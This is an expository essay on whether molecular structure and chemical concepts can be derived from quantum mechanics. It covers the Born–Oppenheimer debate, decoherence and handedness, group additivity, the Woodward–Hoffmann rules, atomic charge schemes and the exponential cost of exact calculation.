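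Chang, Lombardi and Cartwright argue that holding the nuclei still violates the uncertainty principle. Their objection is closely related to the complaint that chemists assume molecular structure instead of deriving it. Huggett and colleagues circulated a reply to Chang, Lombardi and Cartwright in 2024 and revised it in April 2026.

They call the assumption that nuclei are motionless at exact positions "Clamped". They say the procedure needs a different assumption, "Heavy", which is that the nuclei of a stable molecule stay within a small region and have little kinetic energy compared with the electrons.

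Their argument starts from the electronic equation for fixed nuclei. For each placement **R** of the nuclei it has a set of solutions ψₐ, numbered by a, with energies Eₐ(**R**). Any wavefunction of the whole molecule can then take the form

$$\Psi(\mathbf r,\mathbf R)=\sum_a \theta_a(\mathbf R)\,\psi_a(\mathbf r;\mathbf R)$$

where the functions θₐ are whatever makes the sum come out right. Nothing classical has entered at this stage, because the sum only rewrites Ψ, as one might rewrite a musical note as a sum of pure tones.

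Suppose two terms, with well-separated energies E₁ and E₂, contributed equally to a stationary state. The electronic part of the Hamiltonian would multiply one term by E₁ and the other by E₂, but in a stationary state the full Hamiltonian has to multiply both by the same number. The kinetic energy of the nuclei would have to make up the difference. If Heavy is true, that kinetic energy is far too small, so a single term must dominate and Ψ is approximately θ₁ψ₁. The further approximation that ψ₁ changes only slowly as the nuclei move then gives the usual equation for quantum nuclei on an energy surface. Heavy fails where two surfaces meet, so the physicist has to check that the solution stays away from such places.

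Lombardi and colleagues reply that they never adopted Clamped, and they agree that the procedure's final wavefunctions are legitimate quantum states. This is a little hard to reconcile with a 2023 paper in which Lombardi described such models as combining classical mechanics for the nuclei with quantum mechanics for the electrons, and Cartwright certainly wrote that the approximation "fundamentally violates quantum mechanics". Their remaining objection is to replacing the nuclear positions, which are operators in quantum mechanics, with ordinary numbers. They say a physicist may treat the speed of light as infinite because the same result follows from the true premise that the objects move slowly, but they see no true premise that could replace the assumption that the nuclei are fixed.

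The obvious approach, letting the nuclei become infinitely heavy, does not work. Sutcliffe and Woolley (2013), in *The Potential Energy Surface in molecular quantum mechanics*, showed that the solutions of the full equation contain no energy surfaces unless one assumes fixed nuclei. If one deletes the nuclear kinetic energy but leaves the positions as operators, the resulting Hamiltonian covers all geometries at once, and its allowed energies form a continuous band with no separate levels and no stable molecule. They had already concluded in 2012 that chemists must first treat the nuclei as classical, distinguishable particles, and only later as quantum ones.

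In their revision, Huggett and colleagues accept the mathematical point as a convincing criticism of a well-known textbook derivation from 1954. The criticism does not apply to their own derivation, which uses a separate electronic equation for each placement of the nuclei. These equations have discrete energy levels at low energies. At high energies, where the molecule flies apart, the levels become continuous and the sum above is difficult to control. Mathematical physicists therefore restrict the calculation to a range of low energies. Lombardi and colleagues object that one has to know the right range beforehand from experiment. But choosing an energy range involves much less chemistry than choosing a structure, and the same range would work for many structures.

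The revision makes two other concessions. The 2024 draft stated that nobody in the scientific literature had ever claimed a violation of the uncertainty principle. Lombardi and colleagues then produced examples from quantum chemists, and the revised paper says only that the mathematical physics literature has never discussed such a violation. It also acknowledges that the Born–Oppenheimer approximation is "far from sufficient" to model structure in the fuller sense that includes bonds and handedness.

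Huggett and colleagues' answer on the uncertainty principle withstands these objections, but it does not address the symmetry problem. As Lombardi and colleagues stress, that problem comes from the full Hamiltonian, before any approximation. Whether it can be solved depends on what the exact solutions contain.

### Calculations without fixed nuclei

Theorists can test this view on a few very small molecules by solving the Schrödinger equation for nuclei and electrons together. *Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Molecular Structure Theory* (2018) takes up Pierre Claverie and Simon Diner's 1980 suggestion to look for structure in the probabilities that the full wavefunction gives for distances and angles between particles.

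*Orientational decoherence within molecules and emergence of the molecular shape* (Mátyus and Cassam-Chenaï, 2020) describes how this works for the hydrogen molecule. The probability of finding one proton at a given place forms a spherical shell around the molecule's centre, with no axis or ends. According to the joint probability for both protons, wherever one is on the shell, the other is almost always on the opposite side, so the pair forms a dumbbell that is equally likely to point in any direction.

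The same calculation gives no shell for the positronium molecule, in which positrons, positively charged particles as light as electrons, replace the protons. The positrons are instead most likely to be found at the centre. Since the forces are identical and only the masses differ, the dumbbell in hydrogen follows from the Hamiltonian. This is direct evidence against the claim that theorists always have to put structure in by hand.

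Three identical nuclei are a harder test because they could form a line or a triangle. In 2004 Mauricio Cafiero and Ludwik Adamowicz wrote that theorists could not tell which from a full calculation unless they ignored the fact that the nuclei are indistinguishable. Twenty years later, a team led by Lucas Lang that included Adamowicz did so without ignoring that fact, for D₃⁺, which has three deuterium nuclei and two electrons. McKenzie reports that they treated the nuclei and electrons alike, respected symmetry under both rotation and the exchange of nuclei, and obtained the triangle that experiments show. The Born–Oppenheimer procedure gives the same triangle.

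McKenzie takes this to show that structure can be predicted from quantum theory in practice as well as in principle. Lang and his colleagues claim less, and in the same paper they call it an open problem why chiral molecules exist in one form or the other, as Lombardi and colleagues point out. D₃⁺ has no isomers and no handedness, so success with it resolves neither the problem of ethanol and the ether nor Hund's paradox.

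No one has done a full calculation for the 35 particles of C₂H₆O, and there is disagreement about what it would give. The philosophers Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert wrote in 2024 that the ground state of the Hamiltonian in such a calculation is a superposition of all the isomers. Lombardi and colleagues reply that the Hamiltonian's symmetry would then require every isomer to have equal probability, whereas chemists find only a few in the laboratory. Both claims overstate what symmetry requires. It requires equal probabilities only for arrangements that a rotation, a reflection or an exchange of identical nuclei turns into one another, and none of these turns ethanol into dimethyl ether. A state that combines ethanol in every orientation, with its identical nuclei exchanged in every way, has all the symmetries of the Hamiltonian without including any other isomer.

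According to McKenzie, the structure of the ground state depends on how the energy difference between two isomers compares with the small vibrational energy that nuclei keep even in the ground state. If the difference is much larger, the ground state has only the structure of the lower-energy isomer, and the higher-energy one appears in an excited state. Ethanol is about 12 kilocalories per mole lower in energy than dimethyl ether, so the exact ground state should be almost entirely ethanol.

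Standard heats of formation place the ether slightly higher in energy than a separated pair of ethylene and water molecules, which contain the same atoms. Strictly speaking, the ether is therefore not a stationary state of the full Hamiltonian. It would eventually fall apart, though the energy barrier means this would take an immensely long time. Deriving the ether would require showing that the particles, once in that arrangement, stay there for as long as chemists observe. That depends on how the wavefunction changes over time, which cannot be determined from a list of exact energy levels alone.

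### Decoherence

The remaining difficulty is handedness, and the most popular explanation for it is decoherence, the loss of interference between the parts of a superposition when a system interacts with its surroundings. Trost and Hornberger worked out how this would happen to D₂S₂ in helium gas. A helium atom that strikes a left-handed molecule is left in a slightly different state from one that strikes a right-handed molecule. If the molecule was in a superposition of the two forms, the collision entangles it with the atom, and the forms can no longer interfere. A molecule that was simply left-handed stays left-handed. When collisions are frequent compared with tunnelling between the forms, they also suppress the tunnelling, so more gas makes the handed forms last longer.

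The main attraction between a helium atom and the molecule is the same for both forms, so it does not stabilise the molecule's handedness. Trost and Hornberger traced the stabilising effect to a weaker part of the attraction, which chemists usually leave out because it cancels when they average over orientations. Even so, it makes about a quarter of collisions at room temperature contribute to the effect. They predict that helium at about a sixty-millionth of atmospheric pressure is enough to stabilise the handedness of D₂S₂. In ordinary air, a molecule undergoes so many collisions that superpositions of the two forms would vanish almost at once. McKenzie gives the same explanation for ammonia, which tunnels freely in a thin, cold gas but has a definite umbrella shape in most other conditions.

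Hendry objects to explanations of this kind in general because the surroundings consist of more molecules, which also have symmetrical Hamiltonians, so any asymmetry they are supposed to supply is a *deus ex machina*. Lombardi and colleagues add that a handed protein can select one form of a drug, but the protein's handedness also needs explaining. Both objections are correct when the explanation requires surroundings that favour one hand. But helium atoms are spherical and favour neither. They make both forms stable, which slow tunnelling had left unexplained.

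A more serious limitation is that Trost and Hornberger took the bond lengths and angles of D₂S₂ as given. Their calculation therefore explains why a molecule that already has a structure keeps its handedness, but not why it has that structure. Lombardi and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Many different arrangements of nuclei are left-handed, so a molecule's handedness does not determine its structure.

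Decoherence also leaves the molecule and the gas in a joint superposition of the left-handed and right-handed forms. Once the interference has gone, the molecule's own statistics match those of a collection in which half the molecules are left-handed and half are right-handed, but the superposition remains. Mátyus and Cassam-Chenaï therefore treat the loss of interference as necessary but not sufficient for classical behaviour. They also asked whether a molecule's own electrons could act as surroundings for its nuclei and give it a definite orientation. In the hydrogen molecule they found only a "blurred shape", with strong interference remaining between different orientations.

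### The measurement problem

The same gap appears whenever someone measures a quantum system. If the system is in a superposition of two states, then according to the Schrödinger equation the measuring instrument ends up in a superposition of two readings, but people only ever see one. Physicists call this the measurement problem and disagree about its solution. Some propose that superpositions collapse through a physical process missing from the equation, others that both readings occur in separate branches of the world, and others that particles have definite positions all along.

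Franklin and Seifert argue that the problem of molecular structure is the measurement problem. If so, whatever explains why an instrument has one reading will also explain why a molecule has one structure, and chemistry presents no special obstacle to reduction. Lombardi and colleagues object that solving the measurement problem would not explain why chemists find some isomers and not others. McKenzie objects that most molecules have only one likely arrangement of nuclei, so there are no alternative structures to choose between.

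Franklin and Seifert seem to be right about handedness but wrong about structure in general. A sugar molecule could be left- or right-handed, and no calculation from the Schrödinger equation selects one. But for ethanol and the ether, the energies, the barrier between them and the history of the sample explain which structure is present. Lombardi and her colleagues have themselves suggested that quantum chemistry might fit better with Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory in which particles always have positions. Adopting it would change the interpretation of physics without giving structure the independent powers Hendry proposes.

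### What would settle it

Those who hold that structure cannot be derived have to give up the premise that a symmetrical wavefunction contains no structure, because the hydrogen and D₃⁺ calculations are counterexamples. They can still make the narrower claim that the exact stationary states of an isolated molecule don't determine its handedness, which appears to be true for the Hamiltonian Dirac had in mind.

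Defenders of derivation have to concede that the Hamiltonian and its stationary states are not enough. They also need the molecule's starting state, its surroundings and some answer to the measurement problem. Derivations in physics ordinarily require the first two. For example, nobody can derive the Earth's orbit from the law of gravity without knowing where the Earth was at some time. The lack of an answer to the measurement problem is a real gap in the derivation, but every science that relies on quantum mechanics shares it.

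A full calculation for a pair of isomers would test the claim about derivation directly. Hydrogen cyanide (HCN) and hydrogen isocyanide (HNC) are a suitable pair because each has only three nuclei and 14 electrons. Theorists would have to start from the particles alone, without fixing the nuclei or choosing likely arrangements, and see whether both structures appear and how fast one turns into the other. If only one appeared, no matter how accurate the calculation, the case for irreducibility would be far stronger.

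Hendry's claim that structure has effects of its own needs an experimental test. Trost and Hornberger proposed using lasers to separate a beam of D₂S₂ into left-handed and right-handed molecules, passing one group through helium, and measuring how many of its molecules had switched handedness at each pressure. If tunnelling stopped near the predicted pressure, the ordinary forces between particles would explain why handedness is stable. If the molecules kept their handedness in a near-perfect vacuum, and neither the weak force nor an error in the calculated tunnelling rate could explain it, physicists would have reason to look for something missing from the Hamiltonian.

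## The view that chemistry needs concepts of its own

Some theoretical chemists think chemistry would need concepts of its own even if a computer could solve the Schrödinger equation exactly for any molecule, given the molecule's starting state and surroundings. Chemists could then look up any energy, shape or reaction rate, but a list of correct numbers, on this view, is not an explanation. These theorists say chemists also need mid-level concepts, such as the bond or the functional group (a cluster of atoms that reacts in much the same way in many molecules). These concepts lie between the fundamental equations and observed behaviour, and people use them to reason and predict.

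People who hold this view can agree with Dirac about what exists and what follows from the physical laws. They deny only that calculation could replace chemistry's concepts. According to the historian Gavroglu, many chemists who used quantum mechanics devised new concepts because they could not solve its equations analytically. If that were the only reason to have such concepts, better computers would make them redundant.

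### Insight and numbers

The British theoretical chemist Charles Coulson asked his colleagues to "give us insight not numbers". He still wanted enough numerical agreement to show that a model was the right one, but thought that chemists could often get deep insight without more than that. Neese, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Chemistry and Quantum Mechanics in 2019*, date Coulson's remark to 1959 and argue that chemists no longer have to choose between insight and numbers, because they can now calculate accurate wavefunctions for large molecules and have tools to interpret the results.

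Coulson was also unusually blunt about the concepts that gave him insight. He wrote a standard textbook on bonding, but he later called the bond "a figment of our own imagination", a remark Philip Ball quotes in *Beyond the bond*. Today in Science History quotes a version from his Royal Society memoir, in which the bond is "no more real than the square root of −1". Physicists use the square root of −1 all the time, including in the Schrödinger equation, so the comparison is less dismissive than it sounds.

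Roald Hoffmann and Jean-Paul Malrieu, theoretical chemists who have relied on computers throughout their careers, give the fullest recent defence of Coulson's position in *Simulation vs. Understanding* (2020). They describe two working tests of understanding that Hoffmann uses. On the first, a chemist understands a measured quantity if she knows which physical mechanisms contribute to it and roughly how much each contributes. On the second, she understands a molecule if she can predict the result of a reliable calculation qualitatively before running it.

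Hoffmann and Malrieu imagine a researcher who calculates a molecule's dipole moment so accurately that experimenters have to revise their measurement. A colleague asks whether the dipole moment would go up or down if a nitro group (NO₂) replaced one of the hydrogens. They conclude that if the researcher can answer only by returning to the computer, he doesn't understand the molecule, and neither does the computer or the person who wrote the software.

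This is partly a decision about how to use the word "understand". With a fast enough computer, the colleague would have an answer in seconds and might not care. But Malrieu's work on pairs of copper ions shows a more practical benefit. Each ion has an unpaired electron, and he wanted to calculate the small energy difference between the states with parallel and opposite spins. A simple model with two electrons in two orbitals gave only 10 to 20 per cent of the measured value. Letting the other electrons respond in the ways theory suggested raised this to about two-thirds. He then added a class of terms that should have contributed nothing according to the same theory, and they supplied almost all of the rest.

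Other chemists adopted the method because its numbers were reliable, but Malrieu still didn't know why the extra terms mattered. He eventually found that the calculation had started with orbitals confined too tightly to the copper ions, and that the extra terms let the orbitals spread. The same fault explained why standard calculations on polyenes, chains of carbon atoms with alternating single and double bonds, exaggerated the difference in length between the two kinds of bond. No one could have learned this from the correct number for copper alone, but Malrieu wouldn't have found the explanation without the heavy calculation. Hoffmann and Malrieu conclude that chemists need both calculation and explanation.

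Their own evidence gives less support to chemical intuition as a way of predicting. Hoffmann's group tried to predict how silane (SiH₄) packs together at very high pressure, and examined 13 structures suggested by chemical experience. Soon after they published the best one, Chris Pickard and Richard Needs found a more stable structure with a program that starts from random arrangements of atoms. Hoffmann reports that such programs have done at least as well as the chemists in every case his group has tried. His group could explain the more stable structure afterwards by comparing its hydrogen bridges with those in diborane, a well-known boron compound. But explaining an answer is much easier than predicting it, and by Hoffmann's second test the group had only partly understood compressed silane, because it got the number of hydrogens around each silicon right but the arrangement wrong.

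### Anderson's argument

The physicist Philip Anderson made a broader argument in "More Is Different", published in *Science* in 1972. He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but wrote that the ability to reduce everything to such laws "does not imply the ability to start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". He called the view that the first ability implies the second the "constructionist hypothesis", and thought it fails because of size and complexity.

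Anderson's main example was broken symmetry. Ammonia's stationary states have the full symmetry of the laws, but a sugar molecule stays in one form, and a crystal stays in one place with its atoms in rows, although the laws favour no position or direction. In the limit of infinitely many particles, the symmetrical state becomes irrelevant, and properties such as rigidity and superconductivity appear. Anderson argued that to predict these properties from the laws alone, a theorist would have to solve a problem with infinitely many particles and then apply the solution to a finite object. It is much easier for physicists to start with superconductivity that experiments have already revealed, identify the symmetry it breaks, and use that to predict further effects.

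Anderson concluded that each level of complexity requires new concepts, and that finding them takes as much creativity as finding the fundamental laws. He showed that people are very unlikely to get from the laws to superconductivity without such concepts, but not that someone with unlimited computing power would need them. For small molecules, theorists have since done some of the construction from the laws that he doubted people could do, as with the triangular shape of D₃⁺. His argument and Hoffmann and Malrieu's therefore concern what people need to understand nature, and every property of a superconductor or a molecule could still follow from physics.

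### Adding up butane

The case for mid-level concepts is easier to judge by looking at how chemists use them. Butane is a chain of four carbon atoms, CH₃–CH₂–CH₂–CH₃. Its heat of formation is the heat absorbed when it forms from graphite and hydrogen gas, and is negative because the reaction releases heat. Calculating this value from the Schrödinger equation requires subtracting very large total energies. Butane's total energy is about −99,000 kilocalories per mole, so chemical accuracy requires an error of no more than about one part in 100,000.

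In 1958 the American chemists Sidney Benson and Jerry Buss published a method that needs only addition. They divided a molecule into groups, each consisting of a central atom with its hydrogens and a list of its other neighbours. In Benson's later tables, a CH₃ attached to one carbon contributes −10.20 kilocalories per mole, and a CH₂ between two carbons contributes −4.93. For butane this gives

$$2(-10.20) + 2(-4.93) = -30.26$$

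The measured value is about −30.0. Benson obtained the group values by fitting them to measurements on hydrocarbons, including butane, so the agreement for butane alone proves little. The same values also work for many other molecules, which is better evidence.

| Molecule | Groups | Sum (kcal/mol) | Measured (kcal/mol) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butane | 2 CH₃, 2 CH₂ | −30.3 | −30.0 | 0.3 |
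| Isobutane | 3 CH₃, 1 CH | −32.5 | −32.1 | 0.4 |
| Decane | 2 CH₃, 8 CH₂ | −59.8 | −59.7 | 0.1 |
| Cyclohexane | 6 CH₂ | −29.6 | −29.4 | 0.2 |
| Cyclopropane | 3 CH₂ | −14.8 | +12.7 | 27.5 |

Isobutane is a branched isomer of butane. Both have three carbon–carbon bonds and ten carbon–hydrogen bonds, so a method that added up one value per bond would give them the same heat of formation. The group values give a difference of 2.2 kilocalories per mole, against a measured 2.1. They fail badly for cyclopropane because its three-membered ring forces the bonds to angles of 60 degrees, while carbon's bonds are most stable at about 110. Benson's tables therefore include a correction for such rings, which chemists can use for other molecules that contain one.

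According to McKenzie, some intermediate units are so useful because they interact only weakly with one another. The electrons in a CH₃ group hardly respond to anything beyond the neighbouring carbon, so the group's contribution barely changes from one chain to the next. Separate exact calculations would give all five measured values in the table, including cyclopropane's, but nobody would learn from any one of them that butane, decane and cyclohexane share the same few numbers.

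### Closing a ring with heat and with light

Group additivity relies on fitted numbers, but the rules that the American chemist Robert Woodward and Hoffmann published in 1965 use only the symmetry of orbitals. One of their examples was butadiene, a chain of four carbons whose ends can join to make a ring called cyclobutene.

Each carbon in butadiene has one electron in a p orbital, which has one lobe above the plane of the molecule and another, of opposite sign, below it. Lobes of the same sign form a bond when they overlap, while lobes of opposite sign repel. The four p orbitals combine into four molecular orbitals. In order of increasing energy, the signs of the upper lobes along the chain are:

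| Molecular orbital | Signs of the upper lobes | Electrons before light is absorbed | Electrons after light is absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ₁ | + + + + | 2 | 2 |
| ψ₂ | + + − − | 2 | 1 |
| ψ₃ | + − − + | 0 | 1 |
| ψ₄ | + − + − | 0 | 0 |

To close the ring, each end carbon has to twist about a quarter-turn so that its lobes point towards the other end. When heat drives the reaction, the highest orbital with electrons in it is ψ₂. Its upper end lobes have opposite signs, so the upper lobe at one end has to meet the lower lobe at the other, which happens if both ends twist in the same direction, for example both clockwise. When light drives the reaction, it lifts an electron into ψ₃, whose upper end lobes have the same sign. These two lobes then have to meet, so the ends twist in opposite directions.

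Considering only the highest orbital is a shortcut for a fuller argument that follows every orbital through the reaction. If the ends twist in the same direction, the molecule looks the same after a half-turn about an axis throughout the process. Under that half-turn, both butadiene and cyclobutene have one filled orbital that keeps its sign and one that changes it, so the electrons can pass smoothly from one pair of orbitals to the other. If the ends twist in opposite directions, the molecule keeps a mirror plane instead. Under reflection, one of butadiene's filled orbitals keeps its sign and the other changes it, but both of cyclobutene's keep theirs. Two electrons would therefore be heading for one of the ring's high-energy orbitals, which gives this route a high energy barrier without light.

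Chemists can check which way the ends turned by attaching a methyl group (CH₃) to the outer side of each. The methyls end up on opposite faces of the ring if the ends twist in the same direction, and on the same face if they twist in opposite directions. When light drives the reaction, both methyls end up on the same face, as the rules require. Heat mainly opens the ring instead of closing it, because the ring is strained, but the same symmetry argument applies in reverse, and the opened chains have the predicted arrangement.

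The rules also cover longer chains. Each additional pair of electrons reverses the prediction, so heat should make the ends of a six-electron chain twist in opposite directions and those of an eight-electron chain twist in the same direction. Rolf Huisgen and his colleagues confirmed the eight-electron prediction in 1967.

The rules apply only to reactions in which all the bonds change in a single step, and they don't give a rate. They also don't determine whether both ends turn clockwise or both turn anticlockwise, which can affect the product. When light opens a cyclobutene ring, the products are often a mixture, although the simple rule allows only one arrangement.

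### Charges on atoms

Some other mid-level concepts are much less secure. Chemists constantly explain reactions by saying that one atom carries a partial negative charge and another a partial positive one. The total electron density ρ(**r**), the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point, is measurable. But an atom in a molecule has no edge, and quantum mechanics has no operator for its charge. To assign one, a chemist has to decide how much of the density belongs to each atom:

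$$q_A = Z_A - \int w_A(\mathbf r)\,\rho(\mathbf r)\,d^3r$$

Here q_A is the charge of atom A and Z_A is the charge of its nucleus, both in units of the proton charge, and w_A is the fraction of the electron density ρ at each point that is assigned to A. The fractions for all the atoms must add up to one everywhere. The Schrödinger equation determines ρ but not w_A.

Fred Hirshfeld's scheme divides the electron density at each point in the proportions that separate neutral atoms would contribute there. Richard Bader's scheme draws a boundary where the density between atoms is lowest and assigns each atom the density on its side. Robert Mulliken's older scheme divides up the mathematical functions used to build the wavefunction rather than the space around the nuclei. It gives each atom the electrons in the functions centred on it and splits shared electrons equally between the atoms. The table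 gives typical values for water.

| Scheme | Charge on oxygen | Charge on each hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Hirshfeld | about −0.3 | about +0.15 |
| Mulliken, very small set of functions | about −0.4 | about +0.2 |
| Mulliken, larger set of functions | about −0.9 | about +0.45 |
| Bader | about −1.2 | about +0.6 |

The schemes all give oxygen a negative charge, but the size of that charge varies by a factor of four. Mulliken's result more than doubles when the chemist changes only the set of functions.

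A chemist can't use water's measured dipole moment to choose between Bader's scheme and Hirshfeld's. If the charges sat exactly at the nuclei, the measured value would require a charge of about −0.66 on oxygen, which none of these schemes gives. But charges don't have to sit at the nuclei. Both schemes assign lopsided densities to the atoms, and once the chemist includes that lopsidedness, both give the same total dipole as the full density.

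### The bonds in C₂

The number of bonds in C₂, a molecule of two carbon atoms found in flames and comets, is a similar case. The molecule has eight outer electrons. In the simplest orbital account, four occupy two bonding orbitals and the effects of the other four roughly cancel, which gives a double bond. In 2012 Sason Shaik and his colleagues argued for a quadruple bond, consisting of a triple bond and a weaker fourth bond between the two electrons that point outwards. They put the fourth bond's strength at roughly 15 kilocalories per mole.

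Critics, including Gernot Frenking and Markus Hermann, compared C₂ with acetylene, which has an undisputed triple bond. The carbons in C₂ are farther apart, at 1.24 ångströms against 1.20, and the link between them is easier to stretch. Shaik's side answered that more bonds between two atoms don't necessarily make the link shorter or stiffer.

Both sides accept the measured length, the energy needed to split the molecule, and the wavefunction. The energy of the fourth bond depends on a comparison with an imaginary state in which the two outward electrons are present but not paired, and that state can reasonably be defined in more than one way. An exact solution of the Schrödinger equation would therefore not settle their disagreement.

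### Recovering the concepts from the equations

A reductionist can reply that chemists can recover these concepts from the wavefunction or the electron density. The most ambitious attempt, Bader's atoms in molecules programme, starts from the electron density alone. Valleys in the density give the boundaries of the atoms, and a ridge of high density between two nuclei indicates a bond. Bader argued that his boundaries follow from quantum mechanics, because some of its theorems about whole molecules also hold for a region enclosed by these boundaries.

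His critics answer that other surfaces also meet the condition he derived, so he still had to choose among them. The bonds his theory identifies also don't always match what chemists mean by the word. Calculations on a helium atom trapped inside adamantane, a small cage of carbon atoms, show ridges of electron density from the helium to the carbons, which his theory counts as bonds. Yet the cage strongly repels the helium, and energy would be released if the helium escaped.

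Another approach is energy decomposition, which splits the energy of a bond into parts such as electrical attraction, repulsion between filled orbitals, and the sharing or transfer of electrons. The parts always add up to the right total, but their sizes depend on the pieces the chemist starts from, even when the Hamiltonian and the final molecule are the same. If she builds a sodium chloride molecule from a positive sodium ion and a negative chloride ion, the method attributes most of the bonding to electrical attraction. If she builds it from neutral atoms, the method attributes a large part to the transfer of an electron.

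Neese and colleagues are right that accurate calculations no longer prevent interpretation. But recovering "atomic charge" or "bond" from them requires one of Nagel's bridge principles, and there is more than one candidate. Having to choose is a problem for anyone who claims to derive the concepts from the equations alone. It doesn't show that molecules contain anything beyond nuclei and electrons, or that all choices are equally good.

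### Which concepts to trust

Hoffmann and Malrieu acknowledge that a satisfying explanation can be false. One of their examples of a failed theory is phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. Some of the reasons they list for why scientists accept a theory, such as its beauty or the quality of its story, have little to do with whether it is true. Others are better guides, especially whether the theory makes a risky prediction, one that most experts would have doubted. The examples above suggest testing a mid-level concept by whether it transfers between molecules, predicts new cases, and has known limits.

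Testing a concept on new cases guards against one that merely redescribes the case it came from. Hoffmann's work on pyrazine, a ring of four carbons with two nitrogens opposite each other, passes this test. His early calculations put two orbitals on the nitrogens at surprisingly different energies and in an unexpected order. He explained both results by the way these orbitals interact through the carbon–carbon bonds between them, and the same explanation then worked for several other kinds of molecule. Later measurements also agreed with the calculated order. Hoffmann and Malrieu note that the explanation would have been worthless if that order had been an error of the method.

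Predicting new cases is a harder test, because people can fit a flexible concept to almost any result they already know. The Woodward–Hoffmann rules clearly pass, since their prediction for eight electrons could have been wrong. Hoffmann's account of the unusual sodium chlorides that form under high pressure doesn't pass, because he says it can't predict whether NaCl₄ would be stable and leaves that to the computer. The account connects NaCl₃ to familiar chemistry by treating it as positive sodium ions with chains of three chlorine atoms that share a negative charge. This may still help chemists remember and teach the structures, but they have less reason to rely on it for a compound nobody has calculated.

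A chemist who knows a concept's limits knows when to stop using it and calculate instead. Chemists can trust group additivity partly because they know that it fails for strained rings and by how much. Atomic charges are useful for comparing similar molecules within one scheme, but they don't justify mixing schemes or treating a charge of −0.9 as a fact about oxygen. The same three tests would apply to features, the patterns inside a neural network that researchers take to stand for something.

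The number of bonds between two carbons does well on all three tests across most of organic chemistry. Typical lengths are 1.54 ångströms for a single bond, 1.34 for a double and 1.20 for a triple, and chemists use the number of bonds to predict how a molecule they have never made will react. The bond in C₂ is 1.24 ångströms long, between a double and a triple. The number of bonds doesn't predict much about this molecule, and chemists do better to use its measured or calculated properties directly.

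## How the cost of exact calculation grows

C₂ has only twelve electrons, so chemists can calculate its properties almost exactly. With a few dozen electrons, an exact calculation is already hopeless because there are too many ways to arrange the electrons among the orbitals.

### Counting configurations

Quantum chemists build a wavefunction from a finite set of orbitals, called a basis. Each orbital can hold one electron of each spin. A configuration is one way of placing all the electrons in the orbitals. The exact ground state within the basis is the sum of all configurations, each multiplied by its own coefficient. A full configuration interaction calculation finds all the coefficients.

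Water has ten electrons, five of each spin, and a modest basis gives it 24 orbitals. There are 42,504 ways to choose five orbitals out of 24. The choice for one spin is independent of the choice for the other, so the number of configurations is

$$\binom{24}{5}^2 = 42{,}504^2 \approx 1.8\times10^{9}$$

At eight bytes each, these numbers fill about 14 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. Benzene (C₆H₆) has 42 electrons. Twelve of them stay close to the carbon nuclei and hardly affect the bonding, so chemists usually leave them out of the count. That leaves 30 electrons, and the same kind of basis gives them 108 orbitals:

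$$\binom{108}{15}^2 \approx 8\times10^{35}$$

The American supercomputer Frontier, which performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, would need some 22 billion years to process each of benzene's numbers once. Benzene's symmetry reduces how many there are by a factor of only about ten.

Even these totals are too low, because a modest basis is only an approximation. An exact calculation for water within 24 orbitals gives an energy more than 100 kilocalories per mole above the true value. Much of that error cancels when chemists compare similar molecules, but they need many more orbitals to remove the rest.

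### Kohn's exponential wall

The physicist Walter Kohn, who shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, made a rougher estimate that doesn't depend on a choice of orbitals. In his *Nobel Lecture* (1999) he assumed that an adequate wavefunction needs between 3 and 10 adjustable numbers for each coordinate. The two electrons of the hydrogen molecule have five independent coordinates, so they need between a few hundred and 100,000 numbers, which is manageable. For N electrons, with p numbers per coordinate, the total is

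$$M = p^{3N}$$

If a computer can optimise a billion numbers and p is only 3, it can handle at most six electrons. Kohn thought that clever methods might extend this to about 20. 100 electrons would require 3³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10¹⁴³. Kohn rounded this up to 10¹⁵⁰ and said that only the logarithm of such estimates should be taken seriously. He called the obstacle an "exponential wall".

Kohn went further and argued that the wavefunction of more than about a thousand electrons is "not a legitimate scientific concept". Nobody could record it, because it would take around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ bits and the accessible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ protons and neutrons. Nobody could calculate it accurately either, because small errors multiply. If a calculated wavefunction for one ten-electron molecule has an overlap of 0.99 with the true one, where 1 is perfect, then the overlap for a hundred separate copies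 of the molecule is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. For a thousand copies it is less than 0.0001.

Yet the calculated energy per molecule is as accurate for the thousand copies as for one. Kohn acknowledged that a wavefunction that fails his test completely can still give accurate energies and electron densities, which depend on only a few variables. The wall therefore rules out a complete table of the wavefunction, but it may not rule out an accurate energy. Every practical method depends on calculating accurate energies without that table.

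### Ways round the wall

Hartree–Fock theory keeps a single configuration and adjusts its orbitals to give the lowest energy. Each electron then responds only to the average charge of the others. For the hydrogen molecule, this gives the right bond length, 0.74 ångströms, but a bond energy of 3.63 electronvolts, compared with 4.75 in experiments. The shortfall, about 26 kilocalories per mole, comes from neglecting correlation, the tendency of electrons to avoid one another individually.

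Coupled cluster theory puts correlation back by letting electrons jump from the Hartree–Fock configuration into empty orbitals:

$$\Psi = e^{\,T_1+T_2+T_3+\cdots}\,\Psi_{\text{HF}}$$

T₁ moves one electron, T₂ moves two together, and so on. The exponential avoids most of the computation. If two electrons jump at one end of a molecule and two others jump at the far end, the theory sets the number for the combined jump equal to the product of the numbers for the separate jumps, so it does not have to be solved for separately. In the benzene example, the two-electron jumps need at most about two million numbers.

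CCSD(T), which chemists often call the "gold standard", solves for the single and double jumps and then estimates the effect of triple jumps from them. Its computing time grows as the seventh power of the size of the molecule. Doubling the molecule multiplies the time by 2⁷, or 128, and a computer twice as fast can treat a molecule only about 10 per cent larger in the same time. The method's error is also not guaranteed to be within chemical accuracy, as Leimkuhler, Kronenberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantum algorithm for weakly correlated molecular electronic ground states with sub-quintic scaling*. CCSD(T) is least reliable where several configurations matter about equally, as when a bond breaks.

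Chemists can avoid seventh-power growth in computing time for many molecules because electrons respond mainly to their immediate surroundings. Local versions of CCSD(T) use this fact to treat distant electrons more crudely. In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) show that the computing time of one such version grew almost in proportion to chain length for hydrocarbons of 20 to 120 carbons. For chains of up to 20 carbons, they compared calculated heats of formation with experiment and found a constant error per carbon. They also cite a calculation on a fragment of a photosynthetic protein with thousands of electrons, which needed only a few computer cores. Kohn's limit of about 20 electrons was far too pessimistic for molecules like these.

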